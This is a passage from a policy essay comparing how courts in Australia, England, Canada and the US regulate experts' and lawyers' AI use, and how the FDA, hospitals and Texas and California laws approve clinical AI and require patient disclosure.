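The best argument for the leave requirement is that using AI can obscure how an expert reached an opinion. Courts let experts give opinions because experts can explain their reasoning, and the note requires a report to set it out. Suppose a chatbot tells the accountant that a series of payments looks fraudulent, and she agrees. She can probably give a convincing explanation in the witness box, but she may have constructed it after agreeing, and the opposing barrister can't cross-examine the chatbot.

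An expert's records may be the only way to find out what happened when she used a chatbot. She cannot recreate them later, because the chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day and its supplier may have withdrawn the version she used. If she has to apply for permission first, she will learn about the duty to keep records before she types her first prompt. The judge can also decide in advance how much of the record is worth keeping, and the other side may be able to object before anyone pays for the analysis.

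Still, this is a stronger argument for keeping records than for requiring leave. The Federal Court of Australia expects people to be able to explain their AI use but doesn't require them to seek permission first, and a lawyer could use the engagement letter to tell an expert to save her prompts. Requiring leave adds a decision by the judge about the method before it produces a result, which is useful only if the judge can assess the method.

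The Chief Justice's public reasons mostly concern a different problem, the plausible but false references that AI generates. According to Neilson, these hallucinations worried him most, and he counted at least 23 further Australian cases since the first. By February 2026 he was citing a database of about 55. He acknowledged that the problem was most common among people without lawyers. The note's rule on citations is the relevant one for these cases. A closer parallel to expert evidence is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a federal department, which Bell criticised for its fabricated references and an invented quotation from a judge. Professional advisers can make these mistakes too, but the other side in a lawsuit could find them by checking the sources, whether or not the court had given leave to use AI.

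### Delay, new versions and judges' knowledge

Delay is the most obvious drawback, since an expert may have to wait for a hearing before she can start. The software may also change before she finishes. Suppose the accountant obtains leave for version 4.1 and the supplier then replaces it with 4.2. The application has to name the version, but it is unclear from the note whether leave extends to an update. A cautious expert would apply again. A better rule might let her continue if she reruns a fixed set of test transactions and reports any change in the results.

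Judges may also lack the knowledge to evaluate the tool. Emilios Kyrou, a Federal Court judge, said in 2026 that nobody had developed comprehensive AI training for Australian judges, and that he did not use AI because he did not understand it well enough (Neilson (2026), in *‘Lack of uniformity’*). He was not speaking about leave applications, and some of his colleagues surely know more. But under the Supreme Court of NSW's *Guidelines Gen AI*, the state's judges should not use generative AI in formulating their reasons for judgment, so they have fewer chances to learn its faults at work. Bell has quoted a warning from Stephen Gageler, Chief Justice of Australia, that AI is developing faster than people can assess its risks and rewards.

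The application does little to fill this gap. A judge can see from it which documents the expert wants to upload, and can refuse leave if the privacy terms are inadequate, but cannot tell whether the tool misses one suspicious payment in a hundred or one in three. The accountant could supply the miss rate by running the tool on 1,000 transactions she had already classified by hand, and a revised note could require such a test. South Australia's guidelines don't require leave but, according to Williams and colleagues' summary, allow experts to use generative AI only where its use is reasonably apparent and its reliability can be established.

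A tribunal can also judge AI-assisted evidence after receiving it. In a disability support case reported in the Open Legal Blog Archive, the government agency complained that experts had used AI to produce reports without adequate quality control. The tribunal did not object in principle to practitioners using AI to write up their own observations, provided they took responsibility for the content, but it still found the evidence of little help.

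Few courts elsewhere appear to have chosen prior permission. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal compares seven sets of guidance in *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, and only the New South Wales rules require leave. The comparison is rather loose, because several of the others address lawyers, litigants or judges instead of experts. England has also moved towards openness about experts' AI use, as So reported in November 2026.

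The cost of applying is also likely to be harder on lawyers with less money. Bell fears a "tiered system of justice" in which large firms can afford specialised AI tools and legal aid lawyers depend on public chatbots. A leave procedure could widen that gap, since large firms can more easily pay for the application and for a secure system that meets the note's conditions on protected material. Standing permission for experts would reduce this problem. Lawyers can already use AI under the note for listed tasks, such as chronologies and document summaries, without applying each time. The court could similarly allow experts to search financial records with AI, for example, if the data stay in a secure system and the expert checks a sample of the results by hand.

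## Deciding what court users must disclose

In its interim report of February 2026, the Civil Justice Council of England and Wales said that parties could already apply to a court for permission to use AI, but that a rule providing for such applications might help. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) says the final report that October did not recommend making anyone apply. The council chose disclosure instead, and only for evidence. Some other courts also want to know about AI use in lawyers' arguments, while others ask about AI use only when they have a reason.

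### How much to disclose

The broadest rules cover any use of generative AI in a filing. In the Northern District of Texas, a party must disclose that use on the brief's first page, and the judge can then order the party to identify the parts prepared with AI. A lawyer who let a chatbot write her whole argument gives the same notice as one who used it for a single paragraph, so the judge learns very little from the notice alone.

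Judge Arteaga's order of May 2025 in Pennsylvania, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to sign a certificate covering every citation in it, including those found without AI. The order applies to every paper filed in his cases, whether or not the person filing has a lawyer, and anyone who ignores it risks a financial penalty or a referral to the state bar. But a lawyer who used no AI doesn't have to sign the certificate, even if she copied her citations from an old brief without reading the cases. A court that mainly worries about false citations could require the certificate from everyone without asking about AI use.

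The Federal Court of Canada has a narrower rule. Under its May 2024 notice, parties must declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph of any document that contains it. They need not declare AI that only criticised human-written text or suggested changes to it, as long as a person considered the suggestions and made the changes. So a lawyer who pastes in two sentences from a chatbot must declare them, but she need not declare asking the chatbot what is wrong with her draft and rebuilding her argument around the answer. The court also promises not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone, which may reduce the disclosure penalty.

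Counting these declarations would not show what share of AI users comply. If 50 of 20,000 filings carried one, the court wouldn't know whether 60 parties had used AI or 10,000.

Singapore's courts ask about AI use only when they have grounds to. The Federal Court of Australia requires experts to disclose AI analysis they rely on, and expects everyone else to be ready to answer questions about their use of AI. English judges already take a similar approach. Their October 2025 guidance, which the Civil Justice Council also quotes, says lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, depending on the context. If a document from someone without a lawyer looks AI-generated, the judge may ask about it and about what checks that person made. An answer about checks is probably more useful than a bare notice that AI was involved. The drawback is that judges need some reason to ask, and they may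 not find one in a polished document.

### What England proposes

The council's final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer. They include a new practice direction (an official supplement to the court rules) that would focus on whether AI has generated or influenced a document's substantive content and give guidance on the existing penalties for misuse.

Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments. Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts could let AI generate or influence the substance of their evidence but would have to disclose it. The report calls for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, who fell outside the working group's terms of reference.

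The position on lawyers' documents barely changed after February. The consultation closed in April, and on 30 June the council reported a strong consensus that lawyers' existing duties were enough, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had agreed that these documents needed no new court rules. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for clearer guidance on every kind of court document, according to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*. Lawyers had an interest in avoiding a new duty, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence that courts don't need one.

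The proposal for witnesses changed more. In February the Civil Justice Council wanted the lawyer to declare, for trial statements only, that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. Respondents disagreed about whether courts needed extra safeguards. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports worries that AI might reshape evidence in ways that are not immediately apparent. But the working group recognised that many of these concerns were not new, and that cross-examination and statements of truth might already deal with them. In June it was still asking whether any disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" the administration of justice, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of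 AI*.

The final version keeps the declaration but has the witness make it. She knows best what she remembers, though she may not know what her lawyer's software did to the draft. The test is now whether AI influenced the substance of the statement, rather than whether it made any of a list of forbidden edits. As Carolino notes, the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. The rule also seems to distinguish statements by who is speaking rather than by whether they are for trial. Lawyers often sign statements themselves, for instance to explain a delay, and Legal Futures reports that these would need a declaration only if the lawyer was giving evidence as a witness of fact.

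Experts would have less to disclose than the council first proposed. In February, it wanted them to name their AI tools and explain every use beyond transcription and other administrative tasks. The final report requires a declaration only where AI generated or influenced the substance. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, told a conference of experts that the declaration might cover the method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the task. So quotes her as saying that it would name the tool "exceptionally although not always".

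That seems too relaxed for some experts. Naming a chatbot that drafted a few background paragraphs adds little. But if the accountant in the fraud claim used software to pick out suspicious payments, the other side can't test how many it missed without knowing which program and version she used. The interim report similarly suggested allowing publicly available machine translation of witness statements if the party named the tool, so that others could use it to check the result.

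### Where influence begins

The February and October tests differ most on uses of AI that affect a witness without adding words to the statement. This table shows whether the declaration could probably still be signed truthfully in each case.

| Use of AI | February test | October test |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes what the witness dictates | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot rephrases a clumsy sentence without changing its meaning | No | Probably |
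| A chatbot turns "he seemed annoyed" into "he was aggressive" | No | No |
| The witness reads an AI summary of her old emails, then dictates | Probably | Doubtful |
| The witness practises for cross-examination with a chatbot after signing | Yes | Yes |

The October test handles the clumsy sentence better, since correcting how someone writes need not change what she says. How it applies to the emails is much less clear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry even routine preparation and research could count as influence.

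During the consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, but pointed out that AI may have generated the documents the witness relies on, Legal Futures reports. For example, a manager might remember a meeting but take its date from minutes that AI software wrote. On a literal reading, AI has influenced her statement, though she would have nothing to declare if a colleague had written the minutes, even if the date was wrong.

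The rule committee could limit the test to AI used in preparing the statement, which is how Local Government Lawyer describes the recommendation. That would exclude the minutes, which the software wrote for another purpose, but not a summary of emails that her solicitor produced for the case. The committee could also ask witnesses a plainer question, such as whether any software had suggested facts or descriptions that they had not already given. Most people could answer that without knowing what "substantive content" means.

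The last row of the table is based on a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court. Partway through the trial, it emerged that the complainant's phone held an AI-assisted summary of the night in question, with practice questions for cross-examination and suggested answers. The judge treated this as coaching and halted the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed him, Legal Futures reports. The complainant had given a recorded interview long before using AI, so the AI could have affected only the answers in cross-examination.

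The court noted that witness coaching usually happens in private, whereas here the jury could see all of it. A declaration attached to the interview would have been true but would have revealed none of this. The AI documents were far more useful to the court because the jury could compare them with the complainant's answers. Lady Justice King still said witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI, and warned complainants in sexual cases that doing so could lead to more intrusive searches of their online activity.

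### The case against a general declaration

The Civil Justice Council's main reason for exempting lawyers is that they already answer for what they file. A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist breaches her professional duties whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a trainee or her own memory. The council lists the penalties a court can impose, from public criticism and costs orders to striking out the case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

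These duties did not prevent the false citations in *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a similar case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister suing a London council cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and given an untrue account of it. In the other case, a solicitor relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

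A duty to declare AI use probably would not have helped in either case. The barrister denied using AI even when the court investigated, so she was unlikely to disclose it in a filing. The solicitor could have truthfully declared that he had not used AI, unless the rule also required him to ask his client. Requiring him to certify that he had read every case cited would have been more useful, because he could not have done so truthfully without finding the problem.

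But lawyers can be responsible for a document and still have to disclose how they made it, as experts would under the council's own proposals. The difference is that a judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who or what wrote it, by checking that the cases it cites exist and support it. An expert's opinion depends partly on her experience and judgment, which the judge can't look up.

The council also notes that AI is spreading through ordinary legal software, which would eventually make a declaration uninformative. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, and ten of them, all written with AI, contain an invented citation. Suppose too that every lawyer who used AI declares it. If 100 lawyers used AI, one declared brief in ten would contain an invented citation, and a clerk would do well to check the declared briefs first. If 900 used it, the figure would be one in 90, close to the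 one in 100 among all briefs. But if careless lawyers are the ones who don't declare, the clerk might do better to start with the undeclared briefs.

As AI spreads, courts have good reason to stop asking whether a lawyer used it at all, but they could still ask about particular uses. The working group disagreed about legal research software, whose results may end up in a skeleton argument. A court could, for instance, ask whether AI found any of the authorities cited, without asking whether it was used for drafting. That question would stay useful for longer than the general one, though probably not forever.

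The council's remaining objection is that declarations would lead to more questions and delay. It offers no figures, and its own account of document disclosure suggests otherwise. Parties have used AI for years to find the relevant documents among millions they may have to hand over. The interim report says, on anecdotal evidence, that they are cooperating over this, and the council knows of no dispute that needed a court to intervene. That may be because both sides save money, whereas a party who learns that AI wrote an opponent's argument has a strong reason to challenge it. But the council accepts some risk of disputes over witnesses' and experts' declarations, so this objection alone can't justify exempting lawyers.

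Together, these arguments make a decent case against requiring a notice that says only that a lawyer used AI. They are weaker against requiring lawyers to confirm that someone has read every authority cited. That requirement applies regardless of who used which tool, and compliance is easy to verify. It would add little to lawyers' existing duties to the court, but signing the confirmation might remind them to fulfill those duties.

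### Whether declarations reduce false citations

Courts have continued to find fabricated citations since *Ayinde*. In March 2026 a Family Court judge in Bournemouth dealt with AI hallucinations in *Re A, B, C, D* (2026), a local authority's case concerning several children. Chief Justice Bell's figures for Australia also rose between 2025 and February 2026.

Counts like these can't show whether declarations work. When Bell gave the higher number, New South Wales had already spent a year requiring authors who used AI to confirm their citations. But his count covered the whole country, and AI use was probably growing. Courts are also likely to notice more false citations once they know to look for them. A good disclosure rule might increase the count at first, if it prompted judges and opponents to check.

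No study seems to have compared how often false citations appear with and without a declaration rule. The rule has clearly failed at least once in Canada. In *Hussein v Canada*, a 2025 immigration case, a lawyer cited nonexistent cases after using an AI research tool and had not made the declaration that the Federal Court requires. The court ordered the lawyer to pay C$100 in costs. One failure does not prove that the rule is useless, since lawyers who checked their citations because of it would go unnoticed.

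A court could test this with fairly little work by taking a random sample of filings from before and after a new rule, looking up every citation, and doing the same for a similar court that did not change its rules. Random sampling would avoid relying on the cases that somebody happened to notice. The comparison court would help separate the effect of the rule from the general growth in AI use, although courts that adopt rules may already have had the most trouble.

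If the court had enough judges, it could also vary the required wording from judge to judge. Some filers would state only that they had used AI, some would certify their citations, and others would do neither. The court could then see whether certifying citations does more good than disclosing AI use. This matters because only the disclosure requires anyone to decide what counts as AI.

### An expert who relied on Copilot

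Experts' use of AI raises harder problems than false citations because there is often nothing to look up to check it. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, an independent social worker acting as an expert used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to help produce her reports. According to So, the reports were a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives or friends who might care for the child, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and could not give the evidence considerable weight.

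A parenting assessment includes the social worker's judgment as well as facts. Suppose a social worker's notes record that a father was late for two visits and apologised each time. From those notes, Copilot might write that he "struggles to prioritise the child's needs". That could be a fair conclusion, but the social worker is supposed to reach it from meeting the father. Mrs Justice Smith described the "erosion of independent judgment" as the main risk of experts' AI use.

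Records could help separate an expert's opinion from the software's output, but they do not always exist. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) discusses research by the charity JUSTICE on social workers who use AI to record and transcribe their meetings. The original audio is not kept, so a social worker who gives evidence months later may have only the AI's version to refresh her memory. Disclosure rules usually exempt transcription, as did the council's original proposal for experts. That exemption makes sense for a speech-to-text program, but less so for a tool that turns an hour's conversation into a page of notes.

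Other courts have discounted AI evidence for more basic reasons. In a dispute over whether a boy should return to New Zealand, a High Court judge gave no weight to AI-generated information about whether his mother could claim state benefits there, the Law Gazette reports. A person qualified in that country's rules could have answered the question. Mosby summarises an American case in which an expert had used Copilot to cross-check his calculations but could not recall his prompts, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reached its results. Disclosing the tool would not have been enough in either case, because nobody could explain where the answer came from.

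The Cornwall expert would have had something to disclose under the council's test, since the judge's finding is worded almost identically. But the council's recommendations cover civil cases, and family courts have their own procedure rules. Even if a similar rule had applied, disclosure would not have made the assessment any more her own work. Its main advantage would have been that the lawyers could have asked about her method as soon as they received the report and, if necessary, arranged a new assessment before the hearing.

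In New South Wales, the expert would have needed the court's permission before using Copilot. A judge might have let her use it to arrange her notes but not to assess the parents, and the family might then have received a usable report the first time. Requiring permission first probably makes most sense in cases like this, because the evidence is hard to replace quickly and delay can harm a child. Discounting a bad report penalises the expert, but it also leaves the court with less evidence about where the child should live.

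Mrs Justice Smith suggested a less burdensome way to get some of this benefit. She advised experts to confirm at the outset whether they may use AI, and to tell their instructing solicitors how they intend to use it even if nobody asks. The solicitor can answer much sooner than a judge could list a hearing, and can tell the expert which tasks to do without AI and which prompts to save. But the solicitor is unlikely to know more about the tool than a judge. She also works for one side, and may be reluctant to turn down a method that produces a favourable report at a lower price.

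## Approving AI for clinical use and telling patients about it

Suppose a hospital in Texas wants software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The maker usually needs permission to sell it from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The hospital may then put the software through its own approval committee. Once a doctor uses it to make a diagnosis, state law requires her to tell the patient. In medicine, then, the maker or a hospital department asks for permission and the clinician makes the disclosure, whereas courts direct their AI rules at the people who prepare evidence and arguments.

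This arrangement protects patients only if somebody reviews the tools that hospitals actually use, and the FDA doesn't review many of the newer ones.

### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell many devices in the lowest class, and some in the middle one, without any review. For the others, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes three main routes to market.

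The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker chooses a similar device already on the market, called a predicate, and submits evidence that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The maker of the tumour software might show that its product finds about as many tumours on stored scans as an older one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the maker does not have to follow new patients to see how well the software works.

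A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, which requires the maker to show independently that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes. Few AI devices take either route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 1,247 AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) came through the 510(k) route. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

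In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that the 510(k) pathway lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. A second scan tool can rely on its similarity to the first, and a third on its similarity to the second, even if the first was never tested in a clinical trial.

### Approving updates in advance

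Makers often want to retrain an AI model after its release, for example on scans from new machines. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. To avoid repeated submissions, a maker can ask the FDA to approve a set of future changes along with the device. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts, which might look like this for the tumour software:

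1. A description of the changes. The maker proposes to retrain the model on images from two more brands of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. The maker will test each new version on patients whose scans it did not use for training. It will release the version only if it finds at least 90% of tumours and wrongly flags no more than 8% of healthy scans.
3. An assessment of their impact. Retraining could improve results on the new scanners but worsen them on the old ones, so the maker will report results for each brand separately.

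FDA staff explained the next steps in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*. For each update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change, whether it followed the plan's methods, and whether the new version met the plan's targets. If so, the maker records the change and releases the update without a new submission. If the new version misses a target, for example by finding only 88% of tumours, the maker can't release it under the plan and would probably need a new submission to release it at all.

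The plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan needs a new authorisation and has to establish the plan again. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, later products could be judged against a version the FDA had never examined.

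This is a form of standing permission, and might also suit AI agents. It avoids a problem seen in New South Wales, where an expert with permission to use version 4.1 of a tool can't be sure that it covers version 4.2. The drawback is that the FDA doesn't examine the updated device before it reaches patients. The agency relies on the maker to run the tests properly, and a plan with weak targets could allow a poor update.

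The targets can be demanding. Fibresolve is a tool that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its plan required an updated version to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The protocol also required checking that the update performed no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

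Change control plans are optional, and most makers did not use them in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (17%) of the 168 devices it examined from that year. The FDA finalised its first guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

### Software that the FDA does not review

Some software that helps doctors make decisions is not legally a medical device. It must meet four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

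1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

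Small differences in what software does can therefore decide whether the FDA reviews it. The table gives some of the agency's examples.

| Outside FDA review | Subject to FDA review |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours from the same information |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings for her to revise | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
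| Lists asthma treatments for a doctor to consider | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes |

The first two examples on the left are outside review only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules. Software that gives a single recommendation does not meet the third condition, but since January 2026 the agency has not enforced its rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Critics had complained that the 2022 guidance imposed unnecessary conditions and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the new policy, makers probably decide for themselves, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate.

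The fourth condition in effect lets makers replace permission with disclosure to the doctor. The FDA recommends that makers describe the intended patients, the information the software uses, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and any data missing for the patient. In one example, the FDA would treat software as a device if it ranks treatments for depression but does not give doctors the full studies behind the ranking or identify those that best match the patient.

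The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. When a decision is urgent, the FDA does not accept disclosure to the doctor as a substitute for review, because she is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device. A doctor in a crowded clinic may not have much time to check either, even if her decisions are less urgent.

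### Approval by the hospital

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) use survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Yet The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The hospital may therefore be the only institution that decides whether clinicians can use tools that write notes or draft messages.

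A hospital committee can test a tool on the hospital's own patients, which the FDA can't easily do. It could run the tumour software on 500 old scans whose diagnoses it already knows. It could then run the software on new scans for a month without showing radiologists the results, and compare the software's findings with theirs. If the tool did well, the committee could approve it for the whole department and set a date to test it again.

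Many hospitals have some of this in place for predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that in 2024, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force among those accountable for evaluating it. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), reports that about three-quarters said more than one body was accountable. That could mean several people check each tool, or that each body assumes another has checked it.

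Healthcare Dive reports that, in the same year, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. These figures probably make testing look more thorough than it is. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models, so a hospital with ten models could count towards the 82% after testing just one.

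Testing on a hospital's own patients appears to be less common. In a study of 2023 survey data, 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them, MedTech Dive reports. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives a figure of 44% for in-house evaluation, apparently because that figure covers tests for bias and the 61% covers tests for accuracy. Rates of testing for accuracy and bias were about the same in 2023 and 2024 when measured in the same way. The rise from 61% to 82% comes from two studies that measured testing differently, so it doesn't show that testing improved in a year.

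The Epic Sepsis Model shows why local testing matters. More than half of US hospitals had deployed it, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. At those rates, if 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would find 23 of them and flag 180 patients in total, at least 157 of whom would not have sepsis.

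A large error like that is easy to detect, but small hospitals may struggle to find smaller ones. Suppose a maker says its software misses 10% of tumours, and a hospital tests it on 50 known cancers. If the software misses eight instead of the expected five, that might be bad luck, since a tool that misses 10% on average would miss eight or more about one time in eight. If it missed 80 out of 500, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. Small hospitals could pool their test cases, or ask a larger hospital with similar patients for its results.

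An average can also hide poor results for some patients. KATE, a system for deciding which emergency patients to see first, was 78.5% accurate for adults but only 67.1% for children, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*.

### What approval catches and misses

Recalls can reveal problems that FDA review missed. Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the events (109) concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

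A later study supports this link less strongly. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device with no safety signals had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Their model also adjusted for the problems reported with each device. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment may hide part of the effect of poor testing.

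Many recalls may have little to do with the AI. In the same study, companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the standalone software. The most frequently reported problems involved people using devices in ways the makers had not expected. FDA review of the software can't prevent all of these problems, but hospitals can reduce them by training staff.

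Devices are also recalled only for faults that somebody notices. If the tumour software misses one cancer in ten instead of the promised one in twenty, each radiologist may see too few missed cancers to suspect a problem. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that approved devices work well.

There is even less evidence about benefits to patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they may have missed some. Devices without a linked trial may still have been tested, since 505 of the 903 devices that Ren and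 colleagues examined had a clinical performance study. But a tool can find more tumours without helping patients live longer, for example if the extra tumours would never have harmed them.

Software can also become less accurate after approval even if nobody changes it. A hospital might buy new scanners or start treating older patients, so that its scans no longer resemble those in the maker's tests. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that performance may degrade for specific patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* adds that this affects underrepresented groups more often, and that few institutions track results for each group. A change control plan may let the maker retrain the model, but only after somebody notices the decline. Recall records are unlikely to show how common these declines are, because they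 include only problems that led a company to act.

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker later supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would let patients benefit from a promising tool sooner and, unlike a permanent one, would give the maker a reason to collect evidence after the sale. Hospital committees could do the same by approving a tool for a year and renewing approval only after testing it on their own patients.

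### What Texas and California tell patients

One of Texas's two laws on telling patients about AI, *S.B. No. 1188*, has been in force since September 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to tell their patients and to review all records created with AI. The law doesn't specify when or how to tell patients, so a doctor could arguably tell them after treatment.

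A second law, HB 149, has been part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* since January 2026. It requires a provider to disclose AI use no later than the day the service or treatment is first provided or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page.

HB 149 is unclear about which uses it covers. It requires disclosure when a provider uses AI "in relation to" health care, which would include software that reads scans. But the notice has to tell patients that they are interacting with an AI system, and a patient whose scan is read by software isn't really interacting with it. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* takes the narrower reading, that the duty applies when the patient interacts with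 AI. A legislature copying this law should make the notice match the uses that trigger it.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters need no notice.

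The law makes an exception if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. An earlier version required a notice on these messages too but let it mention the review, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 3030*. That version would have told more patients about AI. The final one gives providers a reason to check what AI writes. It also makes the notice more informative, because a notice should usually mean that no licensed or certified provider reviewed the message. But the law doesn't define a review, so a doctor who approves 40 drafts in ten minutes may qualify for the exception and still miss a wrong dose.

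The three laws can give quite different answers for the same use of AI.

| Use of AI | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks a possible tumour and a radiologist confirms it | Disclose | Disclose on the broad reading | No notice |
| A hospital chatbot explains a test result without human review | Disclose if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis | Disclose | Notice and contact instructions |
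| A doctor reviews an AI-drafted message about a test result | Disclose only if AI helped with diagnosis or treatment | Disclose on the broad reading | No notice |
| Software books an appointment | No disclosure | Unclear | No notice |

### Consent and AI note-taking

A consent rule lets a patient decide whether the clinician may use an AI tool, while a notice only informs her about it. Consent is therefore closer to a permission rule, with the patient granting permission. None of these three laws requires consent to AI. A patient can generally refuse a scan, but these laws don't give her a right to have the scan without the software.

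AI note-taking during consultations is a harder case. The software records the conversation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Note-taking was the most common use of AI in Richwine and colleagues' survey, and 73% of hospitals used it in 2025.

The disclosure laws don't fit AI note-taking software well. SB 1188 probably doesn't apply if the software only writes down what people said, although it would if the doctor also used the software to suggest a diagnosis. HB 149 applies on the broad reading, but it is debatable whether a patient interacts with software that is only listening. AB 3030 doesn't cover a note for the hospital's own files. It would cover an AI-generated summary sent to the patient, unless a licensed provider had reviewed it.

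Recording laws may matter more than AI disclosure laws. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, whereas in Texas one participant's consent is usually enough. A doctor in California may therefore need a patient's consent to record a consultation, even though AB 3030 doesn't require her to mention the AI. A doctor in Texas may have to disclose the AI but not need the patient's consent to record.

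Doctors have good reason to ask patients before recording a visit, whatever the law requires. The patient loses privacy when the recording starts, so a notice at the end of the visit comes too late. A patient who wants to discuss an affair or drug use may speak less openly if software is listening, and she needs to know beforehand to make that choice. Refusing is also fairly easy because the doctor can write the note herself, whereas refusing the tumour software might mean finding another hospital.

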